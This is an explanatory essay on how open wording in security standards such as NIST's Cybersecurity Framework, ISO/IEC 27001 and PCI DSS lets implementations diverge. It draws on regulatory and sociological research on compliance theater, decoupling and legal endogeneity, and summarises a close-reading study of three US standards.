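# Underspecified Safety Standards: How Implementation Diverges and When Compliance Becomes Theater

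## What safety standards leave to the organizations that follow them

A safety or security standard is a set of written requirements for limiting a risk, such as a stolen card number, a hospital network that stops working or, more recently, an AI model that could help someone build a weapon. Organizations follow standards because a law, contract or customer obliges them to, or because they find the advice useful. They meet the requirements by putting controls in place, which are specific technical or organizational measures meant to reduce a risk, such as a lock, a password rule or a yearly review of who has access to what. Some standards name the controls, but many state a goal and leave the organization to decide which systems the goal covers, how much protection is enough, how to provide it and how to show that it exists.

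Item PR.AC-7 in version 1.1 of the *Cybersecurity Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for organizations of every kind, leaves each organization to decide how strictly to authenticate its users and devices (check that they are who they claim to be). It calls for authentication "commensurate with the risk of the transaction" and gives single-factor and multi-factor authentication as examples. Single-factor authentication usually means a password. Multi-factor authentication requires two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. One hospital might read the item as requiring a second factor for every remote login, since remote logins are risky. Another might rate the same logins as low risk, keep using only passwords, and cite the same item as justification.

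Even researchers studying compliance could not always tell which reading of a standard was right. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) surveyed security staff about measures that went further than compliance required, then checked many of the answers against the standards. Multi-factor authentication was a common answer. For organizations under the NIST framework, the researchers could not determine whether it exceeded PR.AC-7 or merely met it, so they trusted the respondents.

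NIST (2024) reworded the item in version 2.0 without settling the matter. Cloudaware's *PR.AA-03*, an entry in a cloud-management vendor's catalogue of standards, matches PR.AC-7 to a new item that reads in full "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated". The language about risk has moved up to the category description. The vendor's "Description" begins with "Require multifactor authentication", a line from NIST's Implementation Examples, a separate online list that NIST warns is not "a baseline of required actions". A reader could therefore reasonably conclude from the vendor's page that multi-factor authentication is mandatory and from NIST's document that it is optional.

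By comparison, Requirement 8.4.2 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which covers businesses that handle card payments, reads: "MFA is implemented for all non-console access into the CDE." MFA is multi-factor authentication, and non-console access is access over a network. The CDE, or cardholder data environment, consists of the systems, people and processes that handle card data, plus any system with an unrestricted connection to them. The council adds that two passwords do not count as two factors. It lists exempt accounts, such as those that run automated functions, and has the assessor inspect the configuration and watch staff log in. Some cases are still open to argument, but a password alone plainly fails the requirement for an ordinary employee's account.

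PR.AC-7 is an underspecified requirement, one that leaves open a choice on which the protection depends. Requirement 8.4.2 mostly is not.

### Named controls, measured outcomes and managed processes

Requirement 8.4.2 comes from the kind of standard that names the controls an organization must use, so an outsider can check whether they are in place. A standard can instead set a measurable result and leave the method to the organization. Under a limit on chimney emissions, for example, a factory may fit a filter, change its fuel or run fewer hours, as long as its measured emissions stay within the limit.

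Security has few results that can be measured directly. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2024) quotes the legal scholar David Thaw, who says that professionals and regulators judge security more by whether an organization follows certain practices than by whether those practices work, partly because demonstrating success means proving a negative. A year without breaches may mean that the defenses were good or that nobody attacked. NIST calls the items in its framework "outcomes" in the sense of desirable states of affairs ("Users, services, and hardware are authenticated"), and they include no numbers to test them against.

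A management-based standard requires an organization to plan and run its own process for finding its risks, deciding what to do about them, recording those decisions and reviewing them later. It does not require specific controls or a measured outcome, though its requirements for the process can be quite demanding. This is easy to miss from outside because the documents are long and often use the word "shall".

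Real standards mix the styles, so it helps to ask of any single requirement which choices remain open. There are five that matter here:

- scope, meaning which systems, sites, people and data the requirement covers;
- threshold, meaning how much is enough, how often, or how soon;
- control, meaning which measure does the work;
- proof, meaning what evidence shows that the measure exists and functions;
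- assessor, meaning who judges the evidence, whether an auditor, a scanner, a certifier or the organization itself.

PR.AC-7 leaves all five choices to the organization. Requirement 8.4.2 fixes the control and the proof, and largely fixes the scope. The choices also interact, so a company can easily accept a very strict control if it can decide that the control covers only one small room.

### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0

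NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. Earlier versions were titled *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, but version 2.0 is for organizations of any size and sector. Adoption is voluntary except where a government requires it.

The core of the framework is a three-level list. Six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) divide into 22 categories, which divide into 106 subcategories, each describing a desired outcome in a sentence. An organization uses the list by writing profiles. A Current Profile records the outcomes it achieves or, in NIST's wording, is "attempting to achieve". A Target Profile records the outcomes it has chosen as goals. The organization turns the differences between the two into an action plan. It sets the scope of each profile and can write as many as it likes, such as one for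 the entire company and another for ransomware attacks on the finance systems.

The organization also sets its own thresholds. Under item GV.RM-02, it establishes statements of risk appetite and risk tolerance, and other items refer back to risk. For example, software is to be "maintained, replaced, and removed commensurate with risk". By contrast, PCI DSS gives businesses 30 days to patch critical vulnerabilities, according to SecurityMetrics' *Updates to PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

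The CSF also defines four tiers, from Partial (Tier 1) to Adaptive (Tier 4), which organizations may use or ignore. NIST's *Using the CSF Tiers* (2024) describes the tiers as characterizing the rigor of an organization's governance and risk management, which is not the same as how hard the organization is to break into. A Tier 1 organization handles risk case by case, while a Tier 4 organization adapts continuously and considers its risks when budgeting. NIST encourages organizations to move to higher tiers where risks or legal mandates are greater, or where the benefits justify the cost, but each organization weighs the costs and benefits itself.

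NIST issues no certificate and prescribes no audit. A company's statement that it follows the framework is therefore a self-attestation, a claim no outsider has checked, unless the company or someone with power over it arranges a check separately. The framework "does not prescribe outcomes nor how they may be achieved", and its preface states that implementations will vary "by necessity".

Choi argues that "standard" is a misleading word for NIST's software frameworks, because standards usually make a practice uniform and these frameworks allow a wide range of practices. This matters more when laws rely on these frameworks. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defense against data-breach lawsuits if their written security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, NIST's among them. Charlotte Tschider, cited in Choi's notes, observes that flexible standards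 make it very hard for a court to determine whether a company's security was reasonable. Still, Choi does not conclude that NIST should have been stricter. The agency spent decades trying to write uniform federal computing standards and did best where the task was narrow, as with data encryption. It could not keep up with industry on programming languages, and its standards became less valuable as the task became more complex. On this reading, NIST leaves the choices open because nobody knows how to settle them well.

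### ISO/IEC 27001:2022

ISO/IEC 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the clearest management-based standard of the three. It covers information security management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to protect its information. *SS ISO/IEC 27001:2023+A1:2024* (2024), the Singapore Standards eShop's catalogue entry for the national edition, describes the requirements as generic, for organizations of all types and sizes, with risk treatment "tailored to the needs of the organisation".

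The organization first sets the scope of its own management system. Clause 4.3, which the Cloud Security Alliance quotes in its guide, requires it to determine the system's "boundaries and applicability." High Table, a firm that sells templates for this work, points out that the scope statement also determines what the certification audit leaves out. The organization then assesses its risks, ranks them against acceptance criteria it wrote itself, and selects controls for the risks it will not accept.

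At this stage, the organization compares the controls it has selected with Annex A, a catalogue of 93 controls. The 2013 edition had 114, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* attributes the drop mostly to mergers and identifies 11 controls as new. DQS, a certification body, explains that the annex lists possible controls and that organizations may add others from elsewhere. The organization records the result in a Statement of Applicability, a table of which controls it has adopted and why it has excluded the rest.

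Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) is an ordinary example from a Dutch software company. For each control, it lists whether the control applies, the justification and the status. Its scope is fairly broad, covering the company's own corporate information as well as customer information in the development, hosting, maintenance, consultancy, sales and support of its online products. A competitor could have limited its scope to hosting and sought a certificate under the same standard. To see the difference, a customer would have to know that the scope statement exists and read it.

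Certification is optional. An organization that wants it hires a certification body, whose auditors check that its management system conforms to the standard. ISO27001security, a reference site on the standard, lists 14 items of documentation required for certification, including the scope, the security policy, the risk assessment process and the Statement of Applicability. Unlike NIST's framework, certification involves an outsider who examines the evidence. But the auditor largely checks whether the organization ran its process and did what it decided to do, so a company that tolerates high risk can conform if it documents its decisions to accept that risk.

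The 2022 edition is still in force. ISO (2024) added a short amendment on climate action, and Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* gives 31 October 2025 as the end of the transition from the 2013 edition.

### PCI DSS 4.0.1

PCI DSS is the most detailed of the three, at about 400 pages. Its twelve principal requirements range from network security controls and protection of stored card data to access control, logging, regular testing and security policy. Each has numbered sub-requirements with testing procedures beside them. The council writes the standard, but payment brands and acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants, decide which businesses must comply and how they must demonstrate it.

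The council's scope covers the cardholder data environment and anything else that could affect the security of card data. The business applies this rule, maps its own data flows and confirms the result every year. It can also reduce the scope by segmentation, which means isolating the card systems so that a compromised machine elsewhere could not affect them. Segmentation is voluntary, but without it the entire network is in scope. The assessor has to verify that the segmentation is adequate, and the council concedes that adequacy is "highly variable" and depends on the network.

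Most thresholds are numbers. The council even defines "every three months" as at least once every 90 to 92 days. Other requirements use the word "periodically", which the council defines as a frequency the business chooses and supports with a documented risk analysis. Under Requirement 8.6.3, for instance, a business changes the passwords of its system accounts as often as its own analysis supports, and makes them complex enough for that interval. These requirements are management-based, although the standard as a whole is prescriptive.

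A business normally takes the "defined approach", in which it implements the controls as the requirement states them and the assessor follows the stated tests. If a legitimate, documented constraint makes that impossible, the business can use a compensating control that addresses the same risk, subject to yearly review. Version 4.0 added a "customized approach" for businesses that would rather design their own controls. Most requirements now include an objective, and a business taking this approach can use any control that meets it. For example, the objective for Requirement 8.4.2 is that nobody can get into the card environment with a single authentication factor.

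The customized approach deliberately requires more work. The business documents each control, performs a targeted risk analysis, tests the control and keeps evidence that it continues to work. The assessor has no ready-made tests and must devise them. An assessor who helped design a control may not devise its tests or assess it. The council intends the approach for organizations with mature risk management and expects it to protect at least as well as the defined requirement. Businesses that assess themselves cannot use it. Neither of the other two standards ties freedom over the control to more proof and a qualified assessor in the same way.

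Who assesses compliance depends on the card brands and banks. Some merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire such as the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024). Others undergo an assessment by a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm, or by an Internal Security Assessor, an employee trained by the council, which results in a Report on Compliance. Approved Scanning Vendors, companies on the council's list, probe internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. The questionnaire and the report each end with a form called an Attestation of Compliance. Outsiders are most likely to see this form, because the council expects service providers to share it with customers and treats the questionnaire or report behind it as potentially sensitive.

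Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, released in June 2024, remains current. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the council collected comments on it from 3 June to 20 July 2026, so a revision may follow. The multi-factor authentication rule in requirement 8.4.2 was only a best practice until 31 March 2025.

The table shows who makes each choice.

| Choice | NIST CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | PCI DSS 4.0.1 |
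|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The organization, for each profile | The organization, in a scope statement | The council sets the rule; the business applies it and may segment |
| Threshold | The organization's risk appetite | The organization's risk criteria | Mostly the council; the business where the text has "periodically" |
| Control | The organization | The organization, after comparison with 93 listed controls | The council, unless the business uses a customized or compensating control |
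| Proof | Open | Required documents and audit evidence | Stated tests, or tests that the assessor devises |
| Assessor | None | A certification body, if the organization wants a certificate | The business itself, an internal assessor or an outside one, as brands and banks decide |

### What people mean by "theater"

Compliance theater is activity that produces evidence of compliance without the protection the requirement was meant to provide, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. People use the term loosely for failures with different causes.

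Both hospitals in the earlier example truthfully reported that they met PR.AC-7, but an attacker with a stolen password could get into only one of them. This is implementation divergence, in which organizations that meet the same requirement end up with materially different protection. Some variation is harmless or even intended, since a village library doesn't need the same defenses as a bank. Divergence becomes a failure when the organizations face similar risks and a patient, an insurer or a court takes "compliant" to mean the same thing for both.

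Suppose a hospital's policy requires a second factor for every remote login, but the help desk has switched it off for half the doctors because they complained. Sociologists call this gap between an organization's stated policy and its practice decoupling. It may have nothing to do with the standard's wording. It can happen even with a requirement as exact as 8.4.2, which is presumably why the council has assessors watch people log in as well as read the settings.

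The hospital could also follow the standard honestly and everywhere, and still be attacked by a route that the standard does not cover. Requirement 12.8 of PCI DSS has this kind of weakness. A business must monitor whether its service providers comply, but the council notes that the business can meet 12.8 even if a provider is not compliant. Other rules apply where the provider's service itself fulfils one of the business's requirements.

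The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may not help with another and can make it worse. More exact wording makes implementations more consistent, but it does little about a help desk that ignores the policy, and if the standard specifies the wrong control, it obliges everyone to adopt the mistake. The failures are also hard to tell apart from outside. When Stevens and colleagues found that most of their respondents did not consider compliance sufficient for baseline security, they noted that the standards might be at fault or that the organizations might not have followed them properly, even if they believed they had. A breach at a certified company is just as ambiguous, and it may also be bad luck, since the PCI council itself presents its requirements as a minimum.

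Similar questions now arise for AI. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. The company both writes and follows the framework, so it makes all five choices itself, except where a law has since removed some of them. Agent security guidance advises organizations on how to secure AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

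## Why open wording could produce empty compliance, and why it might not

Someone eventually has to decide what a phrase like "commensurate with the risk" requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats who should decide, and when, as a question of cost. Lawyers use "standard" more narrowly than security staff do. To a lawyer, a rule is a command whose content the lawmaker settles before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a judge settles the content of a standard afterward, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In these terms, Requirement 8.4.2 of PCI DSS is a rule and PR.AC-7 of NIST's framework is a standard.

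Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because the lawmaker has to study the problem in advance. But a standard is harder to use, because people have to guess what a court will think and the court has to work out an answer for each case. Rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up many times, since one study serves everyone. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily look up what it requires than if they learn the answer only after they have acted. Staff log in remotely at nearly every organization, so on this reasoning a rule for remote logins is probably worth writing, while a rule for connecting one rare laboratory instrument probably isn't.

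Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. A lawmaker can write a rule with many exceptions, as the PCI council did for automated accounts, and a judge can apply an open standard crudely by looking at a single fact. Critics often blame rules for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct, but a standard applied crudely can do the same.

Kaplow's analysis applies imperfectly to security frameworks, because most of them lack a judge who eventually decides what a standard requires. The organization decides this itself, and nobody may ever review its decision unless a breach leads to a lawsuit. It also knows better than any outsider what a real control would cost, so its claim that a measure is disproportionate is hard to dispute.

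### When to require a plan

There is still a good argument for letting organizations fill in the content. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that a government should regulate results if it can measure them cheaply, and can require a specific technology if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Requiring firms to plan makes most sense where neither condition holds.

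Food safety is one of their cases. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has shipped. Plants also differ greatly. Even among juice makers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed, "no two processors use the same source of incoming materials". US regulators therefore required each plant to analyze its own hazards, choose where in its process to control them, set limits at those points and keep records.

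Security as a whole seems to be the same sort of problem, with hard-to-measure results and very different organizations, but some parts of it vary little between organizations. A law firm and a hospital may well use the same email service with the same login page, and the same measures protect both. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can apply their test to each component of a problem separately. That would support an exact rule for common logins and a planning duty for whatever is specific to the organization.

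In their model, the firm first decides whether to pay for planning, without knowing what it will find, and then decides whether to carry out the plan. If planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million, it is worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of uncovering something that benefits only the public, on which the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million, the average payoff drops to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to look. A security risk assessment can create the same reluctance, since a written list of known weaknesses could count against the firm after a breach.

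A regulator may discourage honest planning if it requires only implementation. If it requires only planning, it may get plans that nobody carries out, though this is not inevitable. Massachusetts required large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them, yet about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of those projects presumably saved money. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common situation, firms lack sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through, so the regulator has to check both.

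Loose wording makes both difficult to check. An inspector who must decide whether a procedure is "appropriate" may decide arbitrarily or gradually adopt the firm's own reading. Tighter wording helps the inspector but removes the flexibility that justified open wording. One compromise is to pair a general requirement with detailed, nonbinding guidance, roughly as NIST does with its Implementation Examples. The risk is that people start treating the guidance as binding, as readers of Cloudaware's catalogue page might.

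### How policy and practice come apart

In Coglianese and Lazer's account, a firm adopts empty policies after working out that they are cheaper. Sociologists have a different account, in which an organization can end up with such policies without anyone making that calculation. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations acquire so many similar departments, programs and procedures because outsiders expect them, and an organization without them looks negligent. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps protect an employer from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

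Once an organization has adopted the structure outsiders expect, general rules often fit particular situations badly, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. Organizations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders while staff do whatever the work seems to need. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep inspection light or ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards and government offices tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, partly because that is easier than investigating. The organizations in an industry come to look alike on paper but may show "much diversity in actual practice".

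Meyer and Rowan's theory could describe a group of hospitals with the same access policy and very different logins, though the theory is only partly about vague wording. A school can also decouple its teaching from a government curriculum that is explicit but wrong for its students. The theory depends more on outsiders who reward the form and have trouble judging the results, so exact wording changes little if those outsiders still don't look at what the organization does. Meyer and Rowan don't equate decoupling with fraud, because committed staff often make things work informally behind the official structure. They take no position on whether such organizations are less effective overall.

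Later fieldwork supports their caution about motives. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned, so a gap is weak evidence of bad faith.

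The accounting scholar Michael Power applied a related idea to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). When auditors can't readily inspect the work itself, they inspect the system that is supposed to control it, and organizations then arrange their work to produce the records auditors want. For example, in a yearly review of who has access to which files, a manager who approves 400 accounts in two minutes can produce the same signed form as one who questions every account over a week. An auditor who asks only for the form will give both managers the same credit.

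Some organizations do everything their policies describe and still get little protection, which is also a form of compliance theater. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between means and ends from the gap between policy and practice. For example, a company might give every employee an annual course on fraudulent emails, honestly record who attended, and find that people click on the emails as often as before. An auditor who checks only whether the training took place will find nothing wrong.

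### When courts accept the form

Courts could in principle correct all this, since in Kaplow's scheme they supply the content of an open standard. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that courts can instead take some of that content from the organizations the law is supposed to govern, a process called legal endogeneity. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, which personnel professionals promoted as protection against lawsuits. Courts gradually began to treat these measures as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced this process for grievance procedures in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999).

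This can help when firms discover a procedure that works, because a court that adopts it learns from them with little effort. It becomes a defect when the court asks only whether the procedure exists, not whether it works. The words "reasonably conforms" in Ohio's data-breach defense allow a court to ask either question.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, a 2003 law review article, Krawiec argues that legal defenses based on compliance programs invite imitation. Many areas of US law reduce or remove an organization's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance program. The outward signs of a program, such as a code of conduct, are easy to copy, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether it is really effective, especially after the event. Under the federal sentencing guidelines in force at the time, a program had to be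 "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced", and failure to prevent the offense did not by itself prove the program ineffective. That rule is fair, since no program stops every offense, but it also means that a court can't rely on the offense alone, the one result it can plainly see, to judge the program.

Krawiec expects two kinds of harm. Firms that profit from breaking the law can buy protection from liability without changing their conduct, and honest firms have to buy extra programs of doubtful value because going without them is too risky. She grants that most managers are probably sincere and does not claim that every cooperative form of regulation must fail.

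Her argument needs some adjustment before it applies to security. A firm that fixes prices or underpays women gains from the violation itself, whereas a firm that neglects its security saves money on defenses but gains nothing from being hacked and may lose a great deal. How much it expects to lose matters as much as the wording.

### A worked illustration

In this invented example, a real control costs a firm 100, and paperwork that merely looks like the control costs 20. If an assessor or regulator discovers the sham, the firm pays a penalty of 300.

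The real control always costs 100. The sham costs, on average, 20 plus 300 times the probability of discovery. The two costs are equal when that probability is 80/300, or about 0.27, so a firm that cares only about cost will install the real control if it thinks discovery is more likely than that.

Suppose exact wording gives the assessor a 0.5 chance of recognizing the sham. The sham then costs 170 on average, much more than the real control. Vague wording lets the firm argue that its paperwork is a legitimate reading of the requirement. If that reduces the chance to 0.1, the sham's average cost falls to 50, less than that of the real control. To restore the incentive through the penalty alone, the regulator would have to raise it from 300 to more than 800.

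The example so far assumes that the firm loses nothing in a breach. Suppose that having only paperwork raises the firm's own expected breach losses by 60. The threshold then falls to 20/300, or about 0.07, and the real control is narrowly the better choice for the firm, even under vague wording.

| Situation | Real control | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, discovery probability 0.5 | 100 | 170 |
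| Vague wording, discovery probability 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| Vague wording, and the firm bears 60 in expected breach losses | 100 | 110 |

More generally, the real control is cheaper when its extra cost is less than the expected penalty (the penalty times the probability of discovery) plus the firm's own expected losses. Wording affects this comparison only by changing the probability of discovery, which also depends on other factors. An assessor who never opens the settings page, for example, may have a 0.1 chance of discovering a sham however exact the requirement is.

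An organization's losses from a breach depend on who gets hurt. A hospital bears much of the loss when ransomware (software that locks an organization's files until it pays) stops it from working, but much of the harm falls on patients when thieves copy their records. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem in food, where investigators can rarely trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant has too little reason to prevent illness. Managers also have to estimate these losses, and a manager who thinks a breach won't happen will behave as if the 60 were zero.

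Vague wording can also get honest firms penalized, which the table leaves out. Suppose the assessor rejects half of all shams but also wrongly rejects 30% of real controls, with the same penalty, again ignoring the firm's own breach losses. The real control now costs 190 on average and the sham 170. The sham is cheaper even though assessors catch half of them, because deterrence depends on how well assessors can tell shams from real controls.

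Yet the same fear can make a firm do more than necessary. Suppose a control costs 130 and is so plainly adequate that the assessor would reject it only 5% of the time. Its average cost, counting rejections, is 145, the lowest of the three options. A cautious firm that can afford this control will overspend, while a firm short of cash will only file the paperwork. Vague wording can therefore raise protection at some firms and lower it at others, and its average effect is hard to predict.

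### The case for leaving the choice open

The illustration also assumes that the real control works. Whoever writes an exact requirement has to know which control will work in every organization the requirement covers, for as long as it stays in force.

Firms often know more about their hazards than regulators do. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a plant's staff understand the weaknesses of their equipment and people in a way that a visiting inspector can't, and notice when conditions change. Managers are also more likely to see rules they wrote themselves as reasonable, and so to follow them. A duty to plan can even make a firm look for problems it would have ignored, some of which are worth fixing for the firm's own benefit. But if only the firm can see a hazard, it can leave that hazard out of its plan without the regulator noticing.

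Fixed rules are slow to write and change. According to Choi's history of federal computing standards, NIST spent nearly four-fifths of its direct funding for the work over the first decade on developing standards, but published only 27. Each took about three years to develop internally, or five with an outside industry group, and many early ones dealt with matters such as punch cards and codes for counties. NIST issued 97 more between 1976 and 1986, on topics close to the priorities it had set in 1969. It has since withdrawn nearly all of its federal standards, although it still maintains the main ones for encryption. A private council that revises its own standard can move faster than this, but attackers can move faster still because they don't have to consult anyone.

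An exact requirement can also be wrong for many of the organizations that follow it. Requiring every computer to run a particular kind of protective software makes sense for office laptops, but it may be useless or harmful on a hospital scanner whose manufacturer does not support added software. Money spent arguing about the scanner cannot be spent isolating it from the network. Coglianese and Lazer note a similar effect in pollution control, where firms that must install a given filter may rely on it and never look for ways to use less of the polluting chemical.

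Wijen, writing about sustainability standards in the *Academy of Management Review*, concludes that this is a trade-off. Strict requirements bring practice closer to policy. In opaque fields, where many practices are in use and cause and effect are hard to trace, they can also widen the gap between means and ends, because they don't suit complex local conditions and discourage people from thinking for themselves. Loosening them does the reverse. Wijen thinks careful design can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. Such design would get organizations to adopt the goal as their own and make room for more specialized standards. If this is right, a regulator that measures success by how many organizations comply will tend to write stricter rules and may not notice when they stop helping.

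Coglianese and Lazer collected mixed results from food regulation. Formal compliance was very poor. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors were present in every plant and could see whether staff followed the plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. The FDA visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of those visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years, most processors' plans still did not comply.

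The food nevertheless seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* in the meat that the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven tracked kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. This is nearly the opposite of compliance theater, since the paperwork was poor but the results improved. However, the improvement is not strong evidence for planning rules. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that before-and-after figures don't control for other causes, and the department had introduced numerical limits on *Salmonella* alongside the planning requirement, which may explain some of the improvement.

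Their other two cases are even weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal planning rules dates only from 1992. Massachusetts reported large cuts in toxic emissions, but several neighboring states without comparable planning laws also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. That seems a reasonable starting expectation for security too, where results are harder to measure than bacterial contamination.

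### Predictions

The theories overlap a good deal, but they lead to different expectations about what researchers should find in practice.

1. If wording drives implementation divergence, organizations with similar risks should differ more in actual protection under an open requirement than under an exact one, and assessors should disagree more about the same evidence. If exact requirements produce just as much variation, the cause lies elsewhere.

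2. If weak checking is the main problem, better checking should reduce empty compliance with no change in the wording at all. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that private auditors go easier on the firms that pay them, and an experiment that changed who pays the auditors bears directly on this.

3. If firms weigh costs roughly as in the illustration, the same organization should protect itself better against losses it bears than against losses that fall on others. Its backups should be in better shape than its customers' privacy. Uniform neglect would point toward habit or ignorance instead.

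4. If the gap between policy and practice does most of the damage, organizations that really use their controls should suffer fewer breaches than those that adopt them only symbolically, a comparison that researchers have made in hospitals. If the larger gap is between means and ends, even the sincere adopters should do little better. Breach counts need care here, because an organization with good monitoring may report more breaches simply by noticing them.

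5. If flexibility helps organizations keep up with new attacks, those under open requirements should adopt better controls before any rule obliges them to. If they mostly wait for a mandate, the argument from aging rules loses much of its force, since an outdated rule may still beat a choice that nobody gets around to making.

6. If legal endogeneity extends to security, courts and regulators should increasingly cite the existence of a program, certificate or framework as proof of reasonable care, without asking how well it worked. Decisions that turn on whether a particular control was actually switched on would count against it.

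## Close readings of security standards

The effect of a standard's wording is hard to study in the field, because a weak control may come from a vague requirement or from people ignoring a clear one. To avoid this problem, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020), read three US standards line by line and asked what could still go wrong at an organization that did exactly what the text required and nothing more.

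The first was *Publication 1075* (2016), which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, writes for government bodies that receive federal tax records. The second was PCI DSS 3.2, an earlier version of the current payment card standard. The third was CIP 007-6, in which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets rules for securing the computer systems behind the electric grid.

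Assuming perfect, literal compliance is more realistic than it sounds. All four outside experts the researchers consulted had seen auditors use such documents as checklists, though NIST told the researchers that nobody had meant them to be used that way. When three IRS auditors visited a New York City government network in early 2018, they went through Publication 1075 line by line. The city's compliance team had spent about four months preparing.

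### How the researchers worked

Six researchers with an average of 14 years in digital security each read Publication 1075 independently. They logged every phrase that could lead to poor security if an organization followed it as written. They compared logs at agreed points and dropped any issue that any of them disputed. Four of them then read CIP 007-6, and three read PCI DSS.

To check that they were not just recording personal opinions, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

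α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the readers agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict. *How to Hack Compliance* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on their methods, explains that each reader's verdict on each control counted as 1 (a problem) or 0 (no problem). Publication 1075 scored 0.815, and the other two standards scored 0.801 and 0.797, though the two papers differ on which standard got which score. Researchers usually treat anything above 0.8 as high. As a rough illustration, two readers who each flagged a quarter of the controls at random would disagree on about 38% of them. With an alpha of 0.815, they would disagree on about 7%.

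So experienced readers who share definitions tend to find the same faults, but that doesn't tell us whether assessors agree on who passes. Testing this would require giving several assessors the same requirement and the same evidence and comparing their verdicts, which these researchers did not do. They did drop four issues in Publication 1075 because of disagreement, and all four disagreements were over ambiguous passages. This fits the prediction that open wording divides assessors, but four cases are only weak evidence.

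### What they found

The researchers recorded 148 issues and sorted them by root cause:

- a data vulnerability, where following the text would expose sensitive information;
- an unenforceable control, which nobody could enforce as written, such as a requirement for guards and badge checks that also covers employees working from home;
- an under-defined process, where the text omits a step or detail that security depends on;
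- an ambiguous specification, which readers could interpret in different ways, some of them unsafe.

| | Publication 1075 | PCI DSS 3.2 | CIP 007-6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Unenforceable control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Under-defined process | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Ambiguous specification | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| All issues | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| Controls in the standard | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |

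Under-defined processes and ambiguous specifications make up 100 of the 148 issues, and most of these are underspecified requirements in the sense used here. But the boundaries between the causes are loose. Seven of the CIP 007-6 issues concern vague terms such as "when feasible", yet the researchers classed none of that standard's issues as ambiguous. Publication 1075 omits the step of checking that a backup is clean before restoring it, and the researchers classed this omission as a data vulnerability.

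Section 11.3.3 of PCI DSS required a business to fix the weaknesses found in a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in), but it set no deadline and did not specify who should do the work. A PCI assessor told the researchers that organizations often put off these repairs, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A business that did this could pass every inspection while leaving known weaknesses unfixed for most of the year.

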